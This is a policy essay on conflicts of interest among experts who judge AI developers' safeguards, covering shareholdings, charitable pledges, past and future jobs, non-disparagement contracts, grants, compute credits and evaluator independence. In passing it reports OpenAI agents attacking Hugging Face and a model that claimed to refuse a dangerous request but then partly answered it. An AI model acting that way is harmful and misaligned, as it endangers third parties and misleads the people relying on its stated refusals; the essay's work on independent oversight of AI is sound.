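A new member whose shares are still locked could not obey a rule to sell them immediately. A better rule would require her to sell each block of shares within, say, 30 days of its release. Those sales could still break the law on insider dealing, because she may have learned things from a developer's confidential documents that investors do not know. She could avoid most of that risk by signing an irrevocable instruction, before she sees any documents, to sell each block on its release date. She would still benefit from a high share price until the last sale, so the instruction would shorten the conflict but not end it immediately.

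### What a vote is worth to a shareholder

The size of a holding is only part of a shareholder's incentive. A rough measure is her *expected stake* in a ruling:

expected stake = value of the holding × change in the share price that the ruling would cause × chance that her vote decides it

Suppose the engineer's shares are worth $1.5 million, a ruling against her former employer would cut their price by 4%, and there is a 10% chance that her vote decides the matter. Her expected loss from voting against the company is $1,500,000 × 0.04 × 0.10, or $6,000. For a colleague with $10,000 of shares, the expected loss is $40.

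When opinion is evenly divided, a member of the EU panel has about a 10% chance of casting the deciding vote. An alert needs 31 of 60 votes, so one member's vote is decisive only if exactly 30 of the other 59 vote in favour. The chance of that is 10.3% if each of them votes independently and is equally likely to vote either way. It drops to about 4% if each has a 60% chance of voting in favour, and to less than 0.1% at 70%. On an evenly divided panel of twelve where an alert needs seven votes, the chance is about 23%.

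The table applies the 4% and 10% figures to several holdings. *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say* (Compton, 2026), the source for the last row, reported that about 5,300 Anthropic employees together had shares worth $232 billion.

| Holding | Where the figure comes from | Expected stake |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | Close to the threshold on the EU form | $40 |
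| $15,000 | The National Academies' threshold | $60 |
| $50,000 | The FDA's normal limit for a waiver | $200 |
| $1.5 million | The engineer, for illustration | $6,000 |
| $44 million | The average for Anthropic's staff | About $175,000 |

The average is probably far above what a typical employee has, because people who joined early own much more. Even so, the gap between the rows suggests that a fixed threshold catches people whose financial incentive is smaller than the price of a meal and puts them in the same category as people who could gain or lose a year's salary. Officials therefore need to know the approximate size of a holding.

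Fixed thresholds are also awkward when prices move quickly. Anthropic's prospectus valued its shares at $17.66 at the end of 2025, so 566 of them were worth just under $10,000. At the close of the first day of trading, a Thursday, they were worth about $55,000. The holding was worth $50,300 at Friday's close and $49,600 at Monday's, so its owner would have been over the FDA's $50,000 limit for two days and then under it. A panel can avoid this by valuing holdings on one fixed date for each task, or by using the average price over several months.

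The calculation's second number is a guess, since nobody knows how investors would react to a panel's ruling. The calculation also treats a member's influence as a single vote, when she may persuade colleagues or write the draft. If the engineer were the rapporteur and had an even chance of determining the outcome, her expected stake would be $30,000. The formula also doesn't add up rulings over a whole term or consider how much of her wealth is in the shares.

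Options can rise or fall in value by a much larger percentage than the shares themselves. If a share costs $87.64, an option to buy one at $80 would gain its owner $7.64 if used that day. A 4% rise in the share price would add $3.51 to that gain, an increase of 46%. Officials who value options by the gain available today will understate what the owner could gain from a favourable ruling.

Most importantly, the formula leaves out the psychological effect of owning shares. If small gifts can influence doctors, a $40 stake may matter more than its size suggests, because the shareholder may feel she is on the company's side. Outsiders may also distrust a ruling by shareholders, however small the sums are. The formula is useful for ranking holdings by severity, but a low result doesn't prove that a holding is harmless.

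### Shares pledged to charity

Some people who own shares in developers have promised to give most of them away. In 2023 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and a former member of OpenAI's board, was exploring work on AI safety standards. He disclosed that his wife, Daniela Amodei, was Anthropic's president and had shares in both Anthropic and OpenAI. She had pledged 80% of her Anthropic shares to charity, but the pledge was not legally binding and did not cover her OpenAI shares. Karnofsky said he regularly mentioned the conflict at the start of meetings. He thought he might have to limit himself to advice without formal powers, or leave the field. He also pointed out that many people who advise on standards work directly for AI companies. He joined Anthropic in 2025.

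The ownership table in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists Amodei's holding as about 241 million shares in September 2026, including some options. At the listing price they were worth about $20 billion, so the part she has not pledged would be worth about $4 billion. A panel member whose spouse held that much would have a severe conflict even if the couple fully kept the pledge.

Officials also can't rely much on the pledge. Anthropic's seven founders have promised 80% of their shares, but the company's prospectus describes the promises as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, as Canelakes reports. If a person can withdraw a pledge at any time, a panel should count the shares as hers because she still controls them.

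Binding pledges to give shares to charity are harder to judge. The donor can never spend the money on herself, which is the best argument for ignoring the pledge, but she probably chose the charity because she cares about it, and its income now depends on the share price. The developer may also add to the gift. Canelakes found that about half of Anthropic's staff take part in a donation scheme in which the company gives three shares for every share pledged by longer-serving employees and one for every share pledged by newer staff.

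Suppose the engineer's former employer had such a scheme and she had pledged half of her $1.5 million in shares. Under the earlier assumptions, her personal stake would fall from $6,000 to $3,000. Her charity would have $750,000 of her shares and $2.25 million of the company's, giving it an expected stake of $12,000. The total that depended on her vote would rise from $6,000 to $15,000.

It seems sensible to ignore donated shares only when the donor has given them up for good and has no say over them or the money they raise. If the shares are in a donor-advised fund, she can ask the fund to sell them and invest in something else, so that the amount she can recommend in grants no longer depends on the developer's success. Lock-ups can delay this sale too. Many Anthropic employees can neither sell nor give away most of their shares until spring 2027, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO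 raises hopes for a charitable windfall*.

### Safety staff who accept shares

People who work on safety at developers usually receive shares as well, and some of them will later be strong candidates for panels. In 2025, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about risks from AI, announced that he was joining Anthropic to work on the character of its models, which started an unusually frank public discussion of this conflict of interest. One critic asked why he felt comfortable taking shares. The critic thought that anyone who evaluates a model should first make sure they won't lose a fortune by finding it unsafe, and added that evidence about AI risk is often ambiguous, which can lead even honourable people to rationalise.

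Carlsmith agreed that shares created a real conflict, because they could distort how he read the evidence and make the best decision for him differ from the best decision for the world. He had decided to accept them for now because he could donate some of the money, valued financial freedom and wanted to be able to help his family. He noted that a cash salary can also bias people who are afraid of losing it. If safety staff alone gave up shares, their jobs would pay much less than jobs making models more capable, and some strong researchers would choose the better-paid work. He planned to keep the question open and perhaps give up the shares later.

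Another Anthropic employee thought shares had a tiny influence compared with friends, colleagues and a secure, prestigious job. The employee had argued inside the company for measures that would cost it money, and could not remember thinking about the shares at the time. A critic replied that people are not aware of everything that influences them, so failing to notice a bias is weak evidence that it is absent.

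The critics have the better case where panels are concerned. Carlsmith's point about pay matters to a company that has to recruit safety researchers, but a panel can pay all its members in cash, so none of them needs to own shares. The remark about friends and colleagues is more relevant, because an expert who sells all her shares when she is appointed still has the same friends and habits of thought. This is a good reason for a cooling-off period as well as a rule about shares.

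Another participant in the discussion suggested that a shareholder who warns of danger may be especially credible because she is speaking against her financial interest. Readers of a panel's opinion could reasonably give extra weight to the engineer's vote if she objected to her former employer's safeguards. Officials can't use the same reasoning because they have to decide her role before they know how she will vote.

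### Funds, rivals and suppliers

Most people with a pension own a little of every large listed company through an index fund, so a rule that counted such funds would exclude almost everyone from the panel. The exposure is usually small. If a member has $500,000 in a fund that holds 5% of its money in one developer, she indirectly owns $25,000 of that company, and her expected stake under the earlier assumptions is $100. She also can't sell the developer's shares without leaving the fund. The FDA and the National Academies exempt diversified funds, and an AI panel can do the same.

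Funds that specialise in technology or AI should not get this exemption, because AI companies' shares tend to fall together. When Anthropic's shares fell on their second day of trading, Nvidia and other chip companies fell too, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow*, although investors were also disappointed by Nvidia's results. A ruling that affected every developer could therefore cost the owner of an AI fund nearly as much as it cost someone with shares in a single company.

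Shares in a rival developer usually create the opposite incentive from shares in the company under review. If a ruling against one developer would raise a competitor's share price by 1%, a panel member with $1.5 million in the competitor would gain $15,000 from that ruling. A panel should count rival shares too, but officials need to record whether a member's shares favour approval or rejection, because bias towards rejection can also do harm. It can delay a useful product or a better safeguard, and it can give one company an unearned advantage.

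Large technology companies are harder to classify because several are rivals, investors and suppliers at once. Google competes with Anthropic but also owns part of it. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi, describes contracts in the company's prospectus that commit Anthropic to spend $111 billion on Google's cloud computing, $110 billion on Amazon's and $31 billion on Microsoft's, whether or not it uses the capacity. Anthropic will also pay up to $86 billion to rent Nvidia's chips from two smaller firms. Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic’s Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025) reports that Nvidia and Microsoft also made major deals with Anthropic in November 2025.

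These links involve large sums, but the amount at stake for an individual shareholder is often small. If a stake in a developer makes up 5% of a cloud company's value, a 4% fall in the developer's value would lower the cloud company's value by only 0.2%. A panel member with $50,000 of shares in the cloud company would lose $100, and her expected stake would be $10. Contracts that require a customer to pay regardless of use also protect the supplier from a ruling about one model.

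A ruling that slowed the whole industry could reduce demand for chips and computing for years. Members should therefore declare direct holdings in large suppliers and investors every time. Officials could treat these holdings as a serious conflict only when the panel considers a rule for all developers, or when the supplier's business depends heavily on the company under review. Holdings in Alphabet, Google's parent, would be a serious conflict in any case because Google builds advanced models itself.

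### Current, former and future jobs

A current employee has the strongest tie. Her salary, promotion and unvested shares depend on the company, and her manager may well learn how she voted. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that a new grant of stock units to Anthropic's chief financial officer in February 2026 was conditional on his staying with the company. Such awards are common, and they give employees a reason to avoid annoying their employer even when a vote would not affect the share price.

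People on leave belong in the same category as current employees. A researcher who takes a year's unpaid leave to serve on a panel has a job to return to, and her shares may keep vesting while she is away. The same applies to someone whose employer lends her to a government. Either becomes a former employee only when she has resigned and has no right to return.

Consultants' incentives vary more. Someone who gave one paid talk to a developer has little to lose by criticising it, whereas an adviser whose contract comes up for renewal every year has a continuing reason to please the client. Some consultants also hold shares, as Anthropic's lock-up terms for consultants show. In the FDA voting data, bias appeared strongest among experts who sat on advisory boards for only one company, so a standing advisory role with a single developer should count as employment even if the pay is modest.

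Former employees no longer depend on the company for a salary, but they may still have shares in it, friends there and a reputation that rests on work they did there. The engineer would find it awkward to call her own filters inadequate even if she had never owned a share. This interest in reputation lasts as long as the company uses the work or later systems based on it, rather than for a fixed period.

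Talks about a future job are easy to underrate because no money has changed hands. Suppose a job at a developer would pay a professor $1 million more than her university over the next few years, and voting in the developer's favour would raise her chance of an offer by one percentage point. Her expected gain is $10,000, which is more than the engineer's expected gain from $1.5 million of shares. Her gain also doesn't depend on a close vote, since the company may appreciate her support even if she is on the losing side.

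A rule on prospective jobs has to define when talks begin. Recruiters constantly write to well-known researchers, and a panel member who had to report every message would soon stop reporting any. The duty to report could start when she applies to a developer, agrees to an interview or gives any answer other than a refusal. She would then stop working on tasks involving that developer or its direct competitors until the talks ended. If she turned down an offer, she could return to those tasks, and her declaration would record the dates of the talks.

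### What two American states require of auditors

Two recent state laws address similar conflicts of interest among auditors hired by the developers they check. Illinois enacted the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). From 2028, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they comply with the act. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). The developer may still pay a fee for the audit itself (McDermott, *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*).

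This ownership rule is strict because it covers holdings of any value and applies in both directions. A ban on financial interests does not by itself settle whether an audit firm may send someone who left the developer last month, or whether "auditor" means only the firm or also each person on its team. Anyone who borrows the wording for a panel should apply it to named individuals and their households, and add a separate rule on jobs.

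California's AB 1405 covers a wider range of AI audits. Emerging Technology Observatory's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)* reproduces the bill's text before final passage. That text barred auditors from auditing a company if they had any financial interest in it beyond the fee, or if it had employed them in the previous 12 months. They also could not take a job there within 12 months of completing the audit. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the 2025 version describes the same bars on financial interests and later employment. The bill became law on 9 September 2026, as Chapter 178 of that year's statutes, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Its title now refers to the "registration" of auditors, whereas the earlier text used "enrolled", so a drafter should compare these clauses with the enacted law before copying them.

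The bar on later jobs is worth adopting for panels. Without it, a member could vote to approve a developer's safeguards and accept a job offer from that developer the next day, even if the member and the developer had never discussed a job before the vote.

### How long a past job should count

No study appears to have compared how experts judge a former employer one, three and five years after leaving, so the choice between these periods has to rest on the likely effects of each.

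| | One year | Three years | Five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing example | The text of AB 1405 before final passage | EMA, for most past jobs | EFSA, for chairs who come from industry |
| The engineer, who left two years ago | Can serve now | Can serve in one year | Can serve in three years |
| Latest date for leaving a developer to serve in November 2026 | November 2025 | November 2023 | November 2021 |

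The case for a one-year waiting period is that knowledge of AI goes out of date quickly. Someone who left a developer in November 2023 has never worked on the safeguards of its current models, so the panel may gain little from her inside experience. A short period also makes it easier for people to leave a company for public service. But after a year, a former employee may still have unsold shares, close friends in the relevant team and a good chance of getting her old job back.

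Three years is long enough for most teams and products to change, and for a former employee to establish a career elsewhere. But a three-year rule would considerably reduce the number of experts available to the panel. Anthropic had just over 800 staff at the time of its 2025 buyback and about 5,300 by September 2026, so most of its people joined recently. If one of them left in November 2026, the rule would keep her from judging the company until November 2029.

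The best argument for a five-year rule is public confidence. People who move between a regulator and the companies it oversees attract suspicion, and a long gap makes it much harder to believe that someone left to do her old employer a favour. For AI, though, five years is close to a permanent ban. Anthropic started in February 2021, so the only former employees who could now help to judge it under such a rule are those who left in its first nine months.

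The waiting period for former employees can vary by task. A reasonable compromise would bar them from judging their old company for three years and its competitors for one, but let them work on general standards sooner. Whatever the period, no member should review her own work. A tie that still exists, such as shares a former employee has kept, should count as a conflict no matter how long ago she left.

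### Contracts that outlast the job

A non-disparagement agreement can bind a former employee for life. In May 2024 journalists revealed that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign such agreements, which also forbade them to mention that the agreements existed. Those who refused risked losing vested equity. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who resigned that spring, declined to sign, although he estimated that the equity he expected to lose was about 85% of his family's net worth. Under its documents, OpenAI could also exclude former staff from tender offers, which were the only practical way for most of them to sell their equity.

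OpenAI withdrew the terms within days of the reports. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said the company had never taken back anybody's vested equity. OpenAI told former staff that it would not cancel their equity, removed the clause from its standard exit documents and released people from existing promises, except where it had made the same promise to them.

Someone bound by the original terms who joined a panel in early 2024 could have risked most of her savings by calling OpenAI's safeguards inadequate, even if she had sold no shares, earned no salary from the company and waited out any cooling-off period. She could not have told the panel why she was keeping quiet. OpenAI never carried out the threat, but that makes little difference because she could not have known that it wouldn't.

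The 2024 release did not cover mutual agreements, and other developers may have terms of their own. Before appointing a candidate, a panel should therefore ask every developer that has employed her for a signed release. The release should say the company will not sue her, cancel her shares or exclude her from a share sale because of anything she says in the panel's work. It should also cover her votes and written opinions, since a promise not to "disparage" a company could apply to a published finding that its safeguards don't work. If the company refuses to sign, officials should assume she is not free to criticise it and keep her out of any decision about its models.

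## Grants, compute credits and access to unreleased models

An expert can depend on a developer without owning shares in it or ever having worked for it. Developers give research grants to academics and compute credits to laboratories and evaluators, and they let some outsiders test models before release. Although none of this is personal income, and many researchers regard it as an ordinary part of their work, it can give them a reason to judge the company that provides it more leniently.

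### Influence without personal gain

Suppose a professor runs a laboratory of ten people, and a developer's grant of $200,000 a year pays for one of them. After three years, the developer decides whether to renew the grant for another three. If the developer learns that she voted against its safeguards, and this lowers the chance of renewal by five percentage points, her laboratory's expected loss on the next $600,000 is $30,000. The engineer with $1.5 million of shares had an expected stake of $6,000. The two sums aren't equivalent, because the professor's university pays her salary and she would lose none of her own money. But her laboratory's expected loss, like the value of a hoped-for job, doesn't depend on the vote being close.

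A professor on the panel who pays a colleague from a developer's grant would have to tell him there was no money for his job if the grant ended. The problem is harder with doctoral students, who need support for several years when a developer may promise compute credits for only one. A professor who would never take money to change her vote may still want to protect her students, and she is unlikely to think of that as a bias.

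Access to an unreleased model can be a stronger tie than money because only its developer can supply it. An evaluator that loses a grant can look for another donor, but without early access it can't do an important part of its job. The most direct evidence of this tie comes from METR, a nonprofit that studies how capable advanced models are and whether people could lose control of them. METR disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its free use of companies' products encourage "a cordial relationship with AI companies", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*.

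METR investigated how OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the investigators say they knew their work might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to look into serious incidents. This concern affected their judgement during drafting, editing and redaction, although they stand by their conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) says the need for good relationships also influenced that project's design. Companies had a "silent exit option", presumably a way to withdraw without a public announcement.

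The investigators were partly concerned for the public, which will learn less if companies stop letting investigators in. A panel member from an evaluator could sincerely believe that a mild opinion now will bring better evidence later, and she might be right. But the panel's task is to judge the safeguard under review. If officials want to soften a finding to keep a developer's cooperation, they should do so openly, after the panel has given its opinion.

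Evaluators don't always lose access when they criticize a company. OpenAI first invited the investigators for two days. After they questioned how OpenAI had compiled its data and pointed out gaps, the company invited them back twice and gave them more data. This is reassuring, but the account comes from an evaluator that kept its access. An evaluator that lost access after a critical finding might have signed a confidentiality agreement that prevented it from saying so.

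### Four tests of a tie's weight

Officials need a way to tell a minor grant from one that keeps a laboratory open. Four tests cover most cases.

| Test | Lighter tie | Heavier tie |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the budget | The developer provides 2% of the laboratory's resources | The developer pays for a third of the staff |
| Replaceability | Credits for routine work that many models can do | Access to a model that nobody else can supply |
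| Who can end it | An independent body awards the developer's money for a fixed term | The developer can stop at any time without giving a reason |
| Control over publication | The developer may point out factual errors | The developer may delay or block publication |

A tie that is minor on three tests can still be serious on the fourth. A $20,000 grant is a small part of most laboratories' budgets, but a professor who accepts one that lets the funder block her papers has given up some of her independence. A developer has less power over the recipient if it has already paid the grant in full than if it pays every quarter, although the recipient can hope for renewal in both cases.

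The test on publication needs the most careful reading because most contracts give the company more than a right to correct errors but less than a right to block publication. For the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI agreed that METR could describe the general scope and terms of the work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. METR's private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 excerpts from the agents' written reasoning. OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so METR paraphrased some of the others. METR also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in places after comments from OpenAI.

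The published report begins with a statement that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the text says so. Such a statement is worth requiring, but it depends on the evaluator's view of what is important. In its *Frontier Risk Report*, METR calls this a subjective judgement and says that the public version omits some details supporting its main claims without noting the omissions.

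SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models know about biology, lets developers see its reports before publication and identify confidential business information for redaction, but gives them no authority to hide a model's performance or an unfavourable finding. Officials should look for a clause like this in an expert's contract. A right to remove "non-public information" is much broader, because almost everything an evaluator learns about an unreleased model is non-public.

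### One laboratory's dependence

A funder's share of a budget is easy to calculate when all the support is in cash. Compute credits are harder to count because the recipient may use far more computing when it is free than it would buy. The sums can be large. METR estimates that it spent about $400,000 of free OpenAI credits on the Hugging Face investigation alone.

Suppose the professor's laboratory has a cash budget of $2 million a year, including the developer's $200,000, and also receives credits that would cost $500,000 at the developer's list price. Her dependence can be worked out in three steps:

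1. At list price, the developer provides $200,000 in cash and $500,000 in credits, or $700,000 of the laboratory's total resources of $2.5 million. Its share is 28%.
2. To find the *replacement cost*, she works out what the same research would cost if the credits stopped. The laboratory uses $300,000 of them to sort and grade large amounts of text, which a cheaper model could do for $60,000. It uses the other $200,000 for experiments on the developer's own public model, for which there is no substitute, so it would have to pay the full price. The replacement cost is $260,000.
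3. On this basis the developer provides $460,000 out of $2.26 million, a share of 20%.

| Method | Developer's support | Total resources | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash only | $200,000 | $2,000,000 | 10% |
| Credits at list price | $700,000 | $2,500,000 | 28% |
| Credits at replacement cost | $460,000 | $2,260,000 | 20% |

If a panel copied the European Food Safety Authority's 25% ceiling on private funding, the professor would have a conflict under the second method but not under the first or third, so the rules have to name a method before anyone applies. List price is easier to check, because the developer's records should show it. Replacement cost better reflects the laboratory's dependence, but it relies on estimates by someone who would like a low figure. A panel could use list price to decide whose ties need a closer look, then let an expert argue for a lower figure by naming the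 substitute she would use and its price.

None of these methods captures access to unreleased models. Suppose two of the ten researchers work only on a model that the developer has not yet released. Public grants pay their salaries, so the developer's share of the budget is the same with or without them. But the developer could stop their work by closing an account. It also pays another researcher's salary, so it has power over the work of three of the ten. Officials should therefore ask whose work would stop if the developer withdrew, as well as how much money the laboratory would lose.

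### METR and Apollo Research

Some evaluators have adopted rules to limit their dependence on developers. METR and Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive the people who use them, take nearly opposite approaches to payment. The table draws on METR's website and on Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025).

| | METR | Apollo Research |
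|---|---|---|
| Payment for an assessment | None from the developer | A fair market rate, which never depends on the result |
| Other money from developers | None, and no donations from staff of leading developers | No grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate |
| Free credits | Accepts them for evaluations, research and engineering | Published norms do not mention them |
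| Staff with conflicts | Reduces conflicts where possible and discloses the rest in its reports | Recuses anyone with a financial interest in the organisation under evaluation |

No developer pays the salaries of METR's staff. METR is funded mainly by donations from foundations and individuals, so it can publish a harsh report without losing a client's fee. Its ban on donations from developers' staff also prevents an indirect conflict of interest, since an evaluator funded by shares those staff had pledged would have an interest in the share price.

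Donations have weaknesses too, since they can stop when a foundation changes its priorities and some donors have strong views about AI. METR also accepts computing credits from AI companies, though it refuses their money. There is a reasonable argument for this, because credits cannot pay salaries and nobody can test a model without running it. But the argument covers only credits spent on testing the company's own models. Credits for general research and engineering save METR money it would otherwise have to raise, much as a grant would. A panel could treat credits for testing as a cost of the test and count the rest as support.

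The argument for Apollo Research's approach is that a market-rate fee pays for a service, so the evaluator has no gift to be grateful for. Fees also grow with demand, so evaluators can hire more people when developers release more models. Apollo also refuses outside grants, which keeps developers from adding favours to the fee.

Still, a ban on outcome-based pay doesn't prevent the developer from hiring a different evaluator next time. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, compare this risk to the case of Arthur Andersen, which overlooked signs of fraud at the energy company Enron while auditing it and earning millions from it in consulting fees. They also say research has found that financial auditors who depend on their clients are biased towards management. An evaluator with twenty clients of similar size could afford to lose one,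 but only a handful of companies build the most advanced models.

Apollo Research announced in January 2026 that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. Such a company can take money from investors, who may also own part of a developer. Apollo's norms exclude investment by the organisations it evaluates but don't cover investors with stakes in developers, so officials should ask about them.

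SecureBio asks some companies to cover the cost of an assessment, does other assessments without payment, and discloses which arrangement applied. OpenAI covered the costs of SecureBio's assessment of GPT-5.5 in April 2026. At the time, another division of SecureBio, which monitors wastewater and nasal swabs for new diseases, was waiting to hear about a grant from the OpenAI Foundation. The foundation owns about a quarter of OpenAI's business, and the two have almost the same board. The foundation later awarded the division $17.2 million.

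SecureBio's evaluators published criticism of GPT-5.5 while the grant was still undecided. They found that the model sometimes said it could not help with a dangerous request and then supplied part of the answer anyway. The two divisions have separate leaders and budgets, and this episode suggests that the separation worked in this case. It can't show whether the evaluators would be equally frank every time a large grant came up for renewal. The case also shows why a rule on money from developers should cover foundations that own a large part of a developer or share its directors.

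An expert from METR seems a safer choice for a panel than one from Apollo Research if the main concern is fees. The difference is much smaller if the main concern is access, because both organisations need developers to give them access to models. The amount of income or access at stake in each engagement matters more than whether the organisation is a nonprofit or a company. An Apollo employee whose firm earns 3% of its income from the developer under review may be more independent than a METR employee whose next two projects depend on that developer's unreleased models.

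### Disclosure by evaluators

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has written a voluntary standard called AEF-1. It sets minimum conditions for an evaluation and includes questions about conflicts of interest. METR contributed to it, and SecureBio has published an account of how it applies the standard. Turned into questions for an expert who works at an evaluator, its commitments on conflicts and independence would read roughly as follows:

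- Did the developer pay for the assessment or cover its costs?
- Did any of the money depend on the result?
- Does a developer have organisational or financial control over the evaluator's work?
- Are there other conflicts of interest that are relevant to this assessment?
- Did the evaluator choose its own methods, and did it control the analysis and the text of its report?
- Did redactions materially affect the conclusions?

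A panel could ask for the completed disclosure instead of creating a new form. It would still need information about the whole organisation, because the disclosure covers one assessment at a time and a series of small contracts can add up to a large share of an evaluator's income.

SecureBio's disclosure for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which NPR describes, also shows how much a developer controls even when no money is involved. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days with the model before release. According to the AEF-1 standard, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio reduced the scope of its work and ended up with four business days. Its access to GPT-5.5 in April was also short, at eight calendar days. A policy director at another evaluator told NPR that outside testers often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

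The short testing period mainly weakens the evidence, but it also affects conflicts of interest. If an evaluator insists on 20 days, the developer may refuse and give the work to a less demanding evaluator. A tester who later joined a panel deciding whether the same model had been tested enough would also be judging her own work, and she might find it awkward to say that her organisation should have refused the job. Because SecureBio disclosed that it had four days, other panel members can at least decide how much to rely on its results.

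Large consulting firms raise a different problem because they may also do business with the companies they evaluate. In mid-September 2026, Anthropic announced that evaluators from Accenture would work inside the company with access similar to that of its own staff. Accenture already had a separate arrangement with Anthropic to promote its AI tools to businesses. When NPR asked both companies about the possible conflict, Anthropic did not respond, and Accenture referred to the two companies' press releases, which did not mention it.

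Accenture's size may protect it to some extent, because a firm with thousands of clients can probably survive losing one, whereas a small evaluator may not. But Anthropic's share of income has to be measured for the relevant team as well as the whole firm, since Anthropic may account for very little of Accenture's total income but nearly all the income of the team that sells Anthropic's tools. A finding that Anthropic's safeguards are inadequate could make that team's work much harder, and the team's managers may influence the evaluators' careers.

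Accenture could reduce the risk by giving the evaluators separate managers and not tying their pay to sales of Anthropic's products. It could also publish the value of the evaluation work and of its sales partnership with Anthropic. Until officials know whether Accenture has taken such measures, they should treat an expert from the company as having two ties to Anthropic, one through each arrangement. A rule modelled on Apollo Research's norms would miss the sales partnership because it would cover grants and investments but not joint business.

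### Is an access agreement a contract?

The Commission's call for applications to the EU panel excludes anyone with a "contractual relationship" with a provider, while the regulation excludes only those whose contracts could affect their independence. A model-access agreement is a contract in the ordinary sense, because the developer promises access and the tester usually promises secrecy in return. Lawyers may negotiate the terms at length, and the law firm Neal & Leroy (2026) says it advised METR on agreements for a pilot project in which METR assessed models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI.

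The call's wording would therefore cover an agreement of this kind. The regulation's wording would probably cover it too if the developer could end access at will or control publication, because either power could make a tester hesitate to criticise the developer. An agreement that guaranteed access for a fixed period and restricted publication only to protect trade secrets would be easier to defend.

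Whether a conflict-of-interest rule applies may also depend on who signed the contract. If METR signs a contract with a developer, a METR employee on the panel has no contract with the developer herself, while a professor who signed the same agreement in her own name does. Their access and their reasons for caution could be identical, so a rule should cover contracts signed by the expert and those signed by an organisation for which she does the work.

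Checking only for contracts can also miss the evaluators in the weakest position. According to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, an older post, companies had given METR credits and some non-public access when it had no formal arrangements or access commitments with them. An evaluator in that situation has no contract to declare, but it may depend more on the developer's goodwill than one with a signed agreement, because the developer has promised it nothing.

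If ordinary terms of service also counted as a contract, the panel could include only people who had never used the systems they were judging. More likely, candidates and officials would ignore the rule, which would make it harder to enforce against someone with a serious contract. Exempting standard terms avoids both problems.

The exemption should not cover special treatment. A researcher who tries to break a model's safeguards may violate its usage terms, and the developer could close her account. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, recommend legal protection for safety research done in good faith. Without that protection, some researchers may depend on a developer's private permission for work that the developer forbids other customers to do. They should declare that permission, since the developer can withdraw it.

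The panel could reduce the problem further by having its secretariat buy accounts for all the members. The contract would then be between the Commission and the developer, so a member who criticised the model could not lose her access. This would not help with unreleased models unless the developer agreed to provide access or the Commission used its legal powers to obtain it.

Confidentiality can also prevent an expert from answering questions about access. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) explains that only the researchers directly involved in work on an unreleased model may know which developer it comes from, and that they refer to it by a codename. A METR employee on a panel might truthfully report no current work with a developer while her colleagues were testing its new model. The tie can't influence her while she doesn't know about it, but it could once she joins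 the project. The panel could ask a senior person at her organisation to answer on its behalf, in confidence, and to update the answer before each task.

The AI Office's planned requirements for outside evaluators will not settle these questions for panel members. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to a workshop on those requirements and says the workshop was not meant to cover independence rules for the scientific panel.

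### Paying evaluators without the developer

Rules on individual experts can limit the damage from their dependence on developers. But many of the best-informed candidates for a panel will depend on developers as long as developers decide who gets money, compute credits and early access to models. Several proposals would take some of those decisions away from developers.

Koivula and Tlaie propose a pooled fund to which each leading company would contribute a fixed share of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, for example 0.05%. At that rate, a company spending $19 billion would contribute $9.5 million, and one spending $100 billion would contribute $50 million. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, choose the assessors and pay them. Assessors would rotate between companies after a set period so that they don't become too close to any of them. They would also have a protected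 way to report interference, and companies that retaliated would face penalties.

A $10 million contribution to the fund would cover the computing for 25 investigations like METR's at Hugging Face, if each used $400,000 in credits. Assessors could pay for their own credits and would owe the developer nothing for them. The fund would also end the link between one company's fee and one assessor's verdict.

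A fund that relies on voluntary contributions still gives its largest donors power. If four companies contributed $50 million, $25 million, $15 million and $10 million, the largest donor could halve the fund's income by leaving. The companies would also share an interest in cheap and lenient tests, though no single company could reward an assessor for approving its own model. A compulsory levy would solve the first problem, because a company could not stop paying when it disliked a report. But a levy would need legislation, and the government collecting it might have its own reasons to want favourable results, such as attracting investment.

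Some AI safety organisations already receive funding from public contracts. METR earns a small part of its income from technical assistance to the EU AI Office, and SecureBio belongs to a group that won a three-year EU contract to monitor chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from AI. These contracts reduce their dependence on developers but tie them to the European Commission. An EU panel member whose employer holds such a contract may hesitate to tell the AI Office that its approach is wrong, so she should declare the contract.

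A third party could also decide which evaluator tests which model, regardless of who pays. A developer can now approach several evaluators and choose the one with the least demanding methods. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement to prevent this, along with disclosure of financial relationships and cooling-off periods in both directions. In the simplest version of third-party assignment, a public body would draw a name from a list of qualified evaluators. But the list would be short. The head of a nonprofit that campaigns for independent checks told NPR that the field has only a few dozen organisations worldwide, and far fewer can test for a particular danger such as help with biological weapons.

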